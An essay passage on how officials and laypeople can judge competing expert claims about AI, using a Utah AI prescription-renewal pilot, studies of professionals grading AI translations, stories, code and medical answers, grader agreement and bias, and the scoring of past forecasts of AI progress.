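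With these numbers, two physicians could outweigh the five researchers. If each physician had tested the chatbot separately on different patients, and each bad verdict halved the odds, the official would end up with odds of 1 to 2, making the claim more likely false than true. But physicians' opinions can depend on one another just as heavily, for instance if hundreds of physicians formed theirs from the same news story about a chatbot's mistake.

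In the Utah dispute, Public Citizen, a consumer group, wrote to support the medical board's letter. The group's agreement adds little evidence about the chatbot unless the group examined the chatbot itself. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that researchers, a more independent source, tested Doctronic's public chatbot and said that flaws persisted after they had told the company. But Utah's version has some safeguards that the public one lacks.

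In an extreme case from Barnett's *Belief Dependence*, Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements, while millions of other people judge by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn says that a chicken is female and the millions say that it is male, an onlooker should regard the two answers as equally likely. Barnett's general rule is that opinions count as one when a person who knew the first could have predicted the rest with certainty. An official can apply a rough version of this rule by asking each expert what they looked at before asking what they concluded.

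Philosophers disagree about how far to take Goldman's principle about dependent opinions. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that it is not true in general. Jennifer Lackey, whose argument Barnett discusses, points out that someone who checks a source before relying on it provides extra evidence that the source is good. For example, an AI researcher might first check whether the benchmark's answers had leaked into the model's training data. If each of the four later researchers had done enough checking to multiply the odds by 1.2, the combined odds would be about 4 to 1 (2 × 1.2⁴).

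Independence alone does not make a group of experts reliable, either. Finnur Dellsén offered a proof that, other things being equal, agreement is better evidence when the experts are more autonomous. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, found that the proof assumes both groups are equally likely to agree on a true claim. Groups whose members influence one another agree more often overall, so this assumption implies that all of their extra agreement is on false claims. If both groups are instead equally likely to agree on a false claim, the result reverses. Wright thinks autonomy is still valuable because it lets people with different knowledge find different faults. Ten identical experts deciding alone are like one person checking the same evidence ten times. The official would therefore probably learn more from a pharmacist than from a sixth AI researcher.

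### Who gains from the answer

When only one of two experts stands to gain from a particular answer, Goldman says a novice with nothing else to go on should trust the other. He cites a 1999 study of economic research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not prove that anyone falsified a result, because companies may have paid mainly for studies of drugs that already looked promising, or withheld disappointing results.

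AI companies have a similar reason to be optimistic about the products they sell. They also have a reason to be optimistic about future models, because investors pay for what they expect those models to do. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, called the pilot a major milestone for access to care, and it was also one for his company. Outside medicine, the Onit study's claim of AI dominance in contract review suited the interests of a company that sells legal software.

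Professions have income, status and standards to protect, and the Utah board's letter touches on all of them. Its eleven signatories are licensed to do the work the chatbot would take over. They described refills as reserved for licensed practitioners, and complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also gave medical reasons, such as the risk that a patient would stay on an outdated treatment for years. A suspension would have served the profession whether or not those reasons were sound, so the official can't tell from the letter which motive mattered most. The signatories may not know either, since interests can distort sincere opinions.

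The board accused the state of letting financial motives override safety. The Utah Department of Commerce denied having any interest in a company's profits, and nothing in the exchange contradicts that. But officials who approved a pilot and publicly called it groundbreaking would still want it to succeed.

A conflict of interest gives the official reason to expect mistakes that favor the expert's interest, and to ask for more evidence before accepting a claim that favors it. It does not show that the claim is false. A doctor who would lose income to a chatbot may still be right that it is dangerous. Motives matter less when somebody else can check the work. If outside pharmacists could re-examine a random sample of the chatbot's renewals, Doctronic's hopes for the result would hardly matter.

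Checking individual results is not always enough, because an interested party can mislead with true results. Levy (2024) notes in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that tobacco companies funded research partly to draw attention to real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. The official should therefore ask what each side has left out. A company may have run tests that it never published, and physicians who list a chatbot's errors may not have counted their own.

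People who speak against their own interest deserve extra attention, since self-interest can't explain what they say. Meehl was a clinician but published evidence in favour of formulas. In Perrone's story, Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, did not oppose AI prescribing, though he wanted it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. Gizzatov sells lease-reading software but dismisses the accuracy figures that vendors advertise. However, a statement can seem to go against the speaker's interest and still serve it. A seller who criticises other sellers' boasts may attract customers by seeming honest, and a developer who warns that a new model is dangerously capable is also advertising its power.

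Goldman considers a bias harder for a novice to detect when a whole field shares it, because the other experts the novice would consult have it too. A shared bias, like a shared benchmark, makes the number of experts who agree weaker evidence. If fifty physicians who oppose the chatbot all fear losing the same source of income, their opinions are not fifty independent judgments. The same is true of fifty AI company employees who support it.

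### Predictions that anyone can check

Goldman suggests that track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can use them even if they can't judge an expert's answers when they are given, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time may be one that anyone can check later. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether an eclipse would be visible from Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that most people don't, and a novice can recognise this without learning any astronomy. A few experts who prove themselves this way can then vouch for others, including people they have trained.

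The Utah pilot could test predictions of this type. In its first phase, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, the review comes soon afterwards, and in the third, physicians check only a random sample. Officials invited the medical board to look at how often the chatbot and the physicians agreed. Before anyone saw the figures, the official could ask both sides how many of the next 1,000 renewals the reviewing physicians would reject. If the AI specialist predicted 5, the board predicted 100 and the physicians rejected 12, the official could see that the AI specialist had judged the system more accurately.

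The count would not settle whether the chatbot was safe. Busy reviewers might approve renewals too readily, or judge them differently because they knew an AI had written them. The board worries about outdated treatment, but the harm from that may not show up for years, and a physician can miss the same problem the chatbot misses. A better prediction would also cover hospital visits, side effects and later prescription changes by patients' usual doctors, and would compare these patients with similar ones whose refills came from doctors.

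Outsiders often have no track record to consult when comparing experts. Goldman concedes that a juror can't investigate how often two expert witnesses have been right before. Grundmann adds that many disciplines make few predictions that a layperson could check.

### When good records mislead

A short track record can mislead people even if it is public and accurately scored. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of researchers estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. In each of 100 rounds, every researcher tosses the coin once, revises their opinion with some random error, and predicts the next toss. Everyone can see everyone else's average Brier score. The Brier score for a toss is the squared difference between the forecast probability of heads and the outcome, counted as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so lower scores are better. A researcher who gave heads a 30% chance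 scores 0.49 if the coin lands heads and 0.09 if it lands tails.

When the researchers learned only from their own tosses, those with the best reputations soon tended to have the most accurate beliefs. Huang then let them also adopt the opinions of whoever had the best record so far. Average accuracy fell, and reputation became a much weaker guide to who was right. The early leaders were partly lucky, and their errors spread as others copied them. By the time the records were long enough to be informative, everyone believed nearly the same thing, so further tosses barely helped distinguish between them.

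A track record takes many predictions to become informative. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 50%. After about 84 tosses, the expected gap between their scores is twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Separating a forecast of 70% from one of 72% takes about 8,400 tosses. A physician or AI researcher with half a dozen public predictions about AI has therefore given very little evidence of forecasting skill, unless most people expected those predictions to fail. Forecasting tournaments help by asking the same people many questions.

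Making the researchers ignore one another for the first 50 rounds worked best in the simulation, greatly improving accuracy once they began to listen. Having half of them choose whom to listen to at random helped only modestly, because they sometimes picked colleagues with poor judgment. An earlier model by Bruner and Holman had a better outcome, with unreliable agents learning to consult reliable ones. Huang thinks one reason is that those agents learned slowly whom to trust, so an early error was less likely to dominate.

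Everyone in Huang's simulation gathers evidence, so it applies to laypeople only indirectly, as a warning about trusting whomever a field admires most. Huang contrasts it with work by Schurz and Herrmann on complete novices, who follow the best past performer or weight several experts by their past success. Novices in those models succeed if they do as well as the best available expert, which helps little if all the experts are poor. Waiting for longer track records is also harder with AI than with coins, because the system changes in the meantime, and an expert who was right about a 2024 chatbot may have been right for reasons that no longer hold.

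### Does choosing well already take expertise?

Levy accepts that people use evidence of all five kinds but argues that using it well takes expertise that novices lack. Scientists rightly rely on one another, and only someone who knows a field can say when its members do so too much. It is also hard to tell whether a company's money distorts research more than competition for grants and prestige does. Even a good track record can be ambiguous, since a driver can tell that new brake pads work but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

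In Levy's view, a novice who tries to settle such matters makes the same mistake as one of Ballantyne's trespassers. In practice, people extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts hospitals will probably trust the medical board, and someone who admires technology companies will probably trust the AI specialists. Each can cite the credentials and agreement of the experts they favor and the bias of the others, so Goldman's list won't help a person who started out trusting the wrong institutions.

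Grundmann's partial answer is that, unless laypeople learn that science has broken its own standards, they can trust it as an institution that usually selects competent people and follow the consensus among its members. This would have worked well for the German television audience. It works less well for AI in medicine, because the question does not belong to any single scientific community, and physicians and AI researchers could each reach a consensus that the other group disputes.

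Levy himself notes that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one from scratch, because a novice can build on what both sides accept. In Utah, the two sides agree on quite a lot. The officials say that before the chatbot can move to the next stage, it must prove consistently safe while physicians review everything. The American College of Physicians, which urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals, would accept them if there were clear, independently validated evidence of safety and physicians kept appropriate oversight. The remaining dispute is largely about who should check the evidence and how much is enough, and an official can understand that without being able to practise medicine or build a chatbot.

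Levy also argues that if a track record could easily settle a dispute, people would already have used it. This argument is persuasive for old controversies such as climate change, but nobody had a track record on AI renewing prescriptions in Utah before 2026. Unlike a television viewer, the official can also order a trial, demand the data or refuse to let the pilot continue.

For everyone else, Levy's remedy is to make trustworthy sources easier to recognise. When people moved to large, anonymous cities, buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller, so they came to rely partly on laws, trade associations and stock exchanges for assurance about goods and credit. A state could do something similar for AI prescribing by requiring companies to report every harmful prescription renewal. It could also have auditors paid by neither the companies nor the medical profession publish the AI systems'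 error rates next to those of doctors.

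## Are professionals reliable judges of AI's work?

An auditor who wants to publish a chatbot's error rate next to doctors' rates must first decide what counts as an error, and will usually ask doctors. For the same reason, lawyers mark AI's contracts and programmers review its code. Professionals therefore have a large say in how a possible competitor is judged. Whether they deserve it depends on whether they notice faults that other people miss, how much they agree with one another, and whether knowing that an AI produced the work changes their judgment of it.

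### Translation, by the sentence and by the article

Machine translation researchers argued about who should judge translations years before chatbots became popular. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that a Microsoft system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did, and significantly better than amateurs. The judges were bilingual crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and they scored one sentence at a time. Microsoft counted the system as equal to the professionals if their scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Unskilled judges make such a test easier to pass, because someone who can't tell a good translation from an adequate one will give both about the same score.

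Microsoft released its data, so other researchers could repeat the comparison with better judges. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) had professional translators choose the better of a human and a machine translation. When they judged single sentences for accuracy, they chose the machine's version 50% of the time and the human's 41%, a gap small enough to be chance. When they judged whole articles, they chose the human's version 52% of the time and the machine's 37%. They also thought the human's English sounded more natural, by 51% to 32% for sentences and 50% to 22% for articles. A sentence that is translated well on its own can still be a bad translation in its article, for instance if it spells a company's name differently from the sentence before.

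In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues found another weakness in the test. Some of the Chinese text was itself a translation from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and so easier for the machine to translate. On articles first written in Chinese, the machine fell short of the human translators. Toral and colleagues also found that, as judges, professional translators agreed with one another more often than non-experts did and were better at telling human translations from machine ones. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) reports a similar split, in which professionals significantly preferred the human translation and non-experts did not.

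The largest of these comparisons is *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), by Freitag and colleagues at Google. Professional translators marked each error in the output of systems from a 2020 translation competition and classified it by type and severity. Crowd workers had already given the same systems overall scores. The two sets of results correlated poorly and ranked the systems quite differently. Many automatic metrics, which score translations without a human judge, correlated with the professionals' judgments better than the crowd workers' scores did.

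Freitag and colleagues also asked professional translators for overall scores. These scores did not show the large gap between human and machine translations that appeared when professionals marked individual errors. Expertise alone was therefore not enough, and the translators also needed a task that made them look for faults. Similarly, a lawyer who checks a lease report against the lease will find more faults than one who reads the report and scores it out of ten.

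Every system in these studies is older than ChatGPT, so the studies don't show whether AI now translates as well as professionals. But they are a reason to distrust any finding of "no difference" until we know who made the comparison and how.

### Poems and stories

Fiction and poetry contain few outright errors, so a preference for human writing could reflect expertise or just taste. In 2024 the philosophers Porter and Machery showed more than 1,600 people poems by ten famous English-language poets and imitations by ChatGPT. The participants correctly judged whether a poem was by a human or AI 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A second group rated the AI's poems higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery think that the AI's poems were easier to understand, and that readers who were not used to poetry mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence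 by the AI.

Trained writers reached the opposite verdict on stories from the same generation of models. In a study that Chakrabarty and colleagues also published in 2024, ten creative-writing experts judged short stories from the *New Yorker* and from AI on 14 pass-or-fail tests, such as whether the characters are complex and whether the ending feels earned. The professionals' stories passed three to ten times as many tests as the AI's, depending on the model.

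These two studies differ in genre and method as well as in their judges, but in 2025 Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon showed the same passages to expert and lay readers. Several AI models and writers trained in leading American graduate programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Readers then compared a human and an AI passage without being told which was which. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing, while lay readers had mixed opinions. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's passages, overwhelmingly for their resemblance to the author's style and more narrowly for quality. On a scale of odds where 1 means no preference, the experts' preference for the AI's passages on quality rose from 0.13 to 1.87.

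That reversal is hard to explain if the experts were simply defending human writers. They had noticed something in the first batch that lay readers often missed, and they changed their verdict when the writing changed. Their first verdict was correct only for chatbots used in the ordinary way, and the second result in the same paper shows that it didn't establish a limit on what AI can do. But a 450-word passage is too short to test plot or character development, so the second verdict doesn't extend to novels.

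### Code that works and code that a project would accept

People don't need professional expertise to check code by running it. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard programming benchmark, relies on this kind of check. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and a model passes if its fix satisfies a set of automatic tests. Maintainers, the people who run such projects, ask for more than that before they merge a change into the project's code.

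*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a METR study, measured the difference by having four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 proposed changes (pull requests, or PRs) written by five AI models. The maintainers didn't know whether each change came from a person or an AI. Roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests would have failed the maintainers' review. Some didn't fix the problem, some broke other parts of the program, and others worked but were badly written. Claude 4 Opus improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly by producing working but poor-quality code instead of outright failures, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved the quality.

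The maintainers were not always consistent with their own projects' past decisions. METR slipped in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR used this as its baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. Because 47 changes is a small sample, the true baseline could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, which would put that model's adjusted score between 42% and 62%. There is still a gap between test scores and maintainers' judgments after allowing for this uncertainty, but its exact size is unclear. METR's evidence that maintainers' acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores is weaker, and mostly disappears if the comparison includes only models that were the best available at the time.

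METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and, unlike a human programmer, no chance to respond to a reviewer. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark that builds maintainers' standards into the scoring. They work at Cognition, which sells an AI programmer called Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for projects they run, spending over 40 hours on each task, and listed what they would require before merging a solution. A solution scores zero if it fails any requirement marked as a blocker. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the requirements that it meets.

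In one task, the AI has to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. Users would see the same text, so a test of the output would pass. The maintainer would still block the change, because if somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. Someone without years of experience maintaining a large program could easily approve it.

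Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter requirements. Some requirements test thoroughness, such as whether the AI fixes a second copy of a bug when the instructions mention only the first. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon, though Carbon ran at a lower effort setting. A solution that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so the share of Fable 5.2's solutions that clear them must be at least 49.1%, and is probably higher. The score is therefore not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge.

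Progress has been fast. In June the best score on the 100 hardest tasks of the first FrontierCode was 34.3%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% on the corresponding part of a revised version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company had told the model to reuse existing code, avoid needless files and aim for "clean, mergeable code". That gives some support to METR's guess that models did poorly partly because their instructions didn't explain what a project's maintainers want, which a new employee also has to learn.

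Cognition gives no score for human programmers on FrontierCode, so the benchmark can't show whether a model writes better code than a typical contributor. Human programmers might not do very well. In 80% of the tasks in the second version, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviews kept finding subtle flaws in the originals. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole in code that maintainers had already accepted. Professionals miss faults in mathematics too. Some of the problems that mathematicians wrote for the FrontierMath benchmark contained errors.

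### How often two experts agree

If two property lawyers disagree about whether a lease report is acceptable, at least one of them is a poor guide to what the profession as a whole would say. The law professors who graded the same essays without a marking guide disagreed widely, and so did some of the translators who marked errors for Freitag and colleagues. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that agreement between pairs of these translators was about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, where 1 would be complete agreement. Agreement was even lower with simpler ways of rating translations.

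The broadest evidence comes from GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI introduced in 2025. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and include preparing a legal brief, a nursing care plan or a financial spreadsheet. An average task takes an experienced professional about seven hours. As Epoch AI explains, an expert in the occupation sees the task and ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a professional. OpenAI reported that two experts who compared the same pair agreed 71% of the time.

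Agreement of 71% sounds high, but two people who guessed at random would often agree as well. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two graders agree on 70% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4, which means their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect. Statisticians usually call that fair to moderate. Agreement among the creative-writing experts in the 2024 study was about the same on a related statistic. GDPval allows ties, so its graders would agree by chance somewhat less than half the time, and their kappa would be a little higher.

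If one piece of work in each pair really is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability p, then two experts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 70% when p is about 82%, so a single expert would pick the worse piece almost one time in five. The majority of three experts would be right about 91% of the time, and the majority of five about 95%.

Noisy graders also pull a win rate towards 50%. If AI's work were better on 90% of tasks, graders like these would report that it won about 75% (0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18). If it were better on only 10%, they would report about 25%. Disagreement among graders can therefore hide AI's superiority as easily as its inferiority, so it isn't enough reason for either side to dismiss an unwelcome result. Extra graders won't correct an error they all share, though, such as a bias towards attractive slides.

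Careful professionals can still disagree about what makes a good answer. One doctor may want an answer to warn about every risk, while another thinks a long list of warnings will stop the patient reading. Neither answer is really better, and averaging the two verdicts hides a disagreement that patients might want to know about.

OpenAI's HealthBench tries to reduce disagreement among experts by having them agree on the standard first. For the original version, published in May 2025, 262 physicians wrote detailed marking criteria for 5,000 conversations about health, and an AI model checks whether an answer meets each one. When OpenAI compared the model with physicians who judged the same criteria, it matched their verdicts better than the average physician did in five of seven areas. That result reflects how often physicians disagree as well as how good the model is at marking.

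The figures OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra come from a later version, HealthBench Professional. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4%, Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.1%. The scores are adjusted for length, since an answer can meet more criteria just by including more. OpenAI tested its competitor's models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 to grade the answers. A 2.5-point difference under those conditions is weak evidence that either company's model is better at medicine.

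### What a win rate leaves out

By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten professionals in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons, a figure Arora examines in *GDPVAL* (2025). Models have improved a great deal in the year since, but OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' report on that model's test scores (2026).

A win rate can depend on how the evaluator treats ties. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), clinical experts compared a specialist medical system (OE) with three general-purpose models. For accuracy, OE won 45.0% of its comparisons with GPT-5.5, 40.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 38.1% with Claude Opus 4.8. OE came out ahead of all three despite winning less than half the time, because the experts often had no preference and chose the other system even less often. When the researchers counted only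 strong preferences, OE kept its lead but all the win rates fell.

Presentation may also affect the verdict. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of GDPval comparisons when the work was plain text, but 45% for spreadsheets and 48% for slides. OpenAI found that Claude was especially good at visual design, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy and following instructions. Graders may have rewarded appearance, but the figures don't prove it, because the plain-text tasks may have been harder or come from different occupations. Good layout is part of a consultant's job, but it matters less in a note about a patient's medicines.

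The most serious limitation of a win rate is that it measures how often one piece of work is better, but not by how much. Suppose an AI reviews leases for tenants like the bakery, and its reports are slightly better than a lawyer's on 99 leases out of 100, saving the tenant $200 each time. On the hundredth, it gets the notice date wrong and the tenant loses $60,000. The AI's win rate is 99%, but tenants who use it are worse off by about $400 a lease on average. A blind grader who compared 100 pairs might never see the error.

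OpenAI asked experts to re-examine GPT-5's losing work on GDPval and rate how bad it was. They considered most of it usable but called just under 3% catastrophic, meaning that it could do real damage if someone acted on it, as a wrong diagnosis could. The win rate counts such a failure the same as a loss over formatting. To compare AI with people properly, though, the experts would also have to rate the severity of the professionals' errors, since lawyers and doctors make catastrophic ones too.

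Detailed marking criteria don't necessarily solve the problem. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested whether HealthBench's criteria give a sound medical answer a higher score than a version containing an error. When the error was a wrong treatment, the sound answer scored higher in 60.5% of 233 pairs, and the two tied in 34.0%. When the error was an omission, ties rose to 55.8%. For wrong doses, between 61% and 76% of pairs tied, and overall the criteria were barely better than chance at identifying the sound answer.

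The likely reason is that physicians write the criteria in advance and mostly list what a good answer should contain. An answer can earn every point by recommending the right drug and telling the patient when to seek help, even if it gives ten times the safe dose. A pharmacist reading the same answer would probably notice the dose. That is a strong reason for professionals to read at least a sample of the answers, even after they have written the criteria. Evaluators can also ask them to look specifically for errors that could cause serious harm and record how severe each one is, as the translators did.

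### When graders know that it is AI

In the 1970s, computer scientists at Stanford worried that graders might be prejudiced against MYCIN, their program that recommended antibiotics by applying several hundred rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. In an evaluation published in 1979, Yu and colleagues gave MYCIN ten meningitis cases and collected prescriptions for the same cases from nine human sources, including five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a trainee and a medical student. Eight outside experts then judged all the prescriptions without knowing that one set came from a computer.

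The experts found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five specialists. MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two judgments out of 80, so the fair conclusion is that it did about as well as the specialists. Perhaps the more useful result is how harshly the experts judged one another. They unknowingly rejected at least 37.5% of each specialist's prescriptions. Without that comparison, MYCIN's 65% would have looked like a failure. FrontierCode and Harvey's legal benchmark have no human scores, so readers have to guess how professionals would have done.

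Later experiments have measured the prejudice directly by changing only the label on the work. *Would Your Doctor Take AI's Advice?* describes one by researchers at MIT and Regensburg University, with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. The doctors diagnosed chest X-rays using advice that was sometimes wrong. Human experts had prepared all of the advice, but the researchers told the doctors that some of it came from an AI. The radiologists gave lower ratings to advice with the AI label. The other doctors, who had less experience reading X-rays, rated both kinds about equally.

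The label giving the advice's source affected the radiologists' opinion of the advice more than their use of it. Both groups made more accurate diagnoses when the advice was right, whatever its supposed source. When it was wrong, 27% of the radiologists and 41% of the other doctors gave an incorrect diagnosis. The radiologists were therefore more biased in judging the advice but better at reading the X-rays. It is better to keep them as evaluators and remove the label than to exclude them for bias and rely on the other doctors, who were less likely to catch a mistake.

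Laypeople also mark down work they believe is AI's. In two experiments published by Reis, Reis and Kunde in 2024, 2,280 people read identical answers to medical questions. They rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic if they believed an AI had written them, alone or with a doctor. Porter and Machery found that readers also gave poems lower ratings when told an AI had written them, whether or not it had.

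AI judges may be more biased by authorship labels than people are. In 2025 Haverals and Martin asked 556 people and 13 AI models to compare passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with versions by GPT-4, sometimes with the labels swapped. Labelling a passage as human-written made people about 14 percentage points more likely to favour it, and AI models about 34 points more likely. Replacing professional judges with AI therefore doesn't remove the need for blind grading.

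These experiments all suggest that a practitioner's opinion of a tool they know to be AI will usually be somewhat too harsh. They don't show how large this bias is in any particular profession, and it could shrink or reverse as people get used to AI or hear about its successes. An evaluator can easily measure it by showing half of the graders the true labels, hiding them from the rest, and comparing the two groups' verdicts.

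Blinding fails when graders recognise an AI's style, because they can then apply their prejudice without a label. In the experiment with imitations of famous authors, software that detects AI writing flagged 97% of the passages from ordinary chatbots but only 3% of those from the specially trained ones. The expert readers may have noticed the same signs, so part of their dislike of the ordinary chatbots' passages could have been dislike of AI. METR's maintainers might likewise have recognised some of the human changes, which their own projects had merged years before. Asking graders to guess the author after they give their verdict would show how often the blinding failed.

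### Work that a blind grader never sees

Blind grading is only possible for work that fits on a page or a screen. A grader comparing two reports on a bakery's lease can't tell that one writer would have asked the owners about their plans. GDPval has the same limitation, because its tasks come with complete instructions and files.

The comparison also covers only the first draft. METR's maintainers rejected some changes for faults that the AI might have corrected in a minute if they had been allowed to point them out. But a draft that looks nearly finished may take a long time to check and repair, and in METR's early 2025 trial, AI slowed experienced programmers down. A grader who sees two finished documents cannot tell how much effort went into either.

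Other faults take years to appear. The two ways of printing a warning behave identically until somebody changes the function, so a maintainer who rejects one is predicting the project's future. The experts who judged MYCIN's prescriptions were also predicting, since no patient took the antibiotics it recommended. Such predictions draw on long experience, but professionals don't always find out whether they were right.

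Evaluators could check some of these predictions by following the work after the grading ends. A software company could record which changes led to bugs or had to be rewritten. A law firm could have an AI and a lawyer each prepare a report on the same lease, and keep both. If a dispute arose years later, the firm could see which report had included a warning about it, but by then it would be using a different AI.

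## Who has predicted AI's test scores and milestones better?

A forecast of an AI's test score can be checked on a known date, while it may take ten years to learn which of two lease reports was better. AI researchers, superforecasters and a few practitioners have made such forecasts since 2016, and enough of the dates have passed to compare their forecasts.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock made a similar comparison for world politics before anyone made one for AI. In the project he published in 2005, specialists forecasting in their own subject struggled to beat people from other fields. On questions such as whether a leader would lose office, they also struggled to beat base-rate extrapolation, which predicts that events will happen as often as they have in the past. Later writers often exaggerated how badly the specialists did. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues point out in *Long-Range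 Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the project never showed experts to be no better than "dart-tossing chimps".

That later paper scores forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, some of them for 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think, so the result is tentative. It suggests that knowing a subject helps with only some forecasts about it, and there is no obvious way to tell in advance whether it will help with a given question about AI.

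### Scoring one forecast

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters and domain experts predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

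Because the event happened, the outcome counts as 1, and the two groups' Brier scores are:

- Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95
- Domain experts: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, so both groups did far worse on this question than if they had said 50%. If AI had missed the gold medal, both would have scored below 0.01.

The experts gave the outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so someone who began with no preference between the two forecasts should now favour the experts' by 3.7 to 1. The Brier scores make the groups look closer because the squared error is nearly the same for any two small probabilities. One question can't show that a forecaster is bad, though, since an event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 times.

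### What AI researchers expected in 2016

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed 352 AI researchers about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, writing simple programs and winning at poker. The researchers estimated how many years until AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do each task.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked the researchers' answers six and a half years later. He judged that AI had achieved ten of the tasks, while their answers implied about nine. He first gave their median forecasts a Brier score of 0.19, then revised it to 0.21 after changing his mind about two tasks. All of the change comes from one task, which required an AI to explain its moves in a computer game. The other task, winning at StarCraft, didn't affect the score because the researchers'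 forecast counted as 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not AI achieves the task.

A score of 0.21 is only a little better than the 0.25 for coin-flip forecasts, but the researchers had the overall pace about right. Their score would have worsened to 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected every task to take two-thirds as long.

The researchers did less well at predicting which tasks AI would achieve. Someone who knew only that AI would achieve ten of the 32 tasks could have given each task a 31% chance and also scored 0.21. The researchers' ranking still had some value, since shuffling their forecasts at random among the tasks would give a worse average score of about 0.27. But they gave six of the ten achieved tasks less than a 50% chance, and most of those six involved language or code, such as transcribing speech and answering open-ended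 questions. AI had still not achieved four tasks that they gave at least a 50% chance, including folding laundry and beating the best human players of Angry Birds. Lawyers, translators and programmers work mostly with words and code, so the researchers expected the abilities that matter most to those professions to arrive later than they did.

Levermore's scoring is also slightly unfair to them because he rounded most forecasts down to the nearest of the three probabilities. A task given a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten counted as 10% for all the time in between.

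### The same questions six years later

Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same wording and about 740 researchers, nearly all of them new. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the two sets of answers and found the second much worse. The median researcher expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had beaten leading professionals, including a former champion, in 2019. The median date was 2025 for writing a standard sorting program and for grouping unfamiliar images, but AI had done both in 2021.

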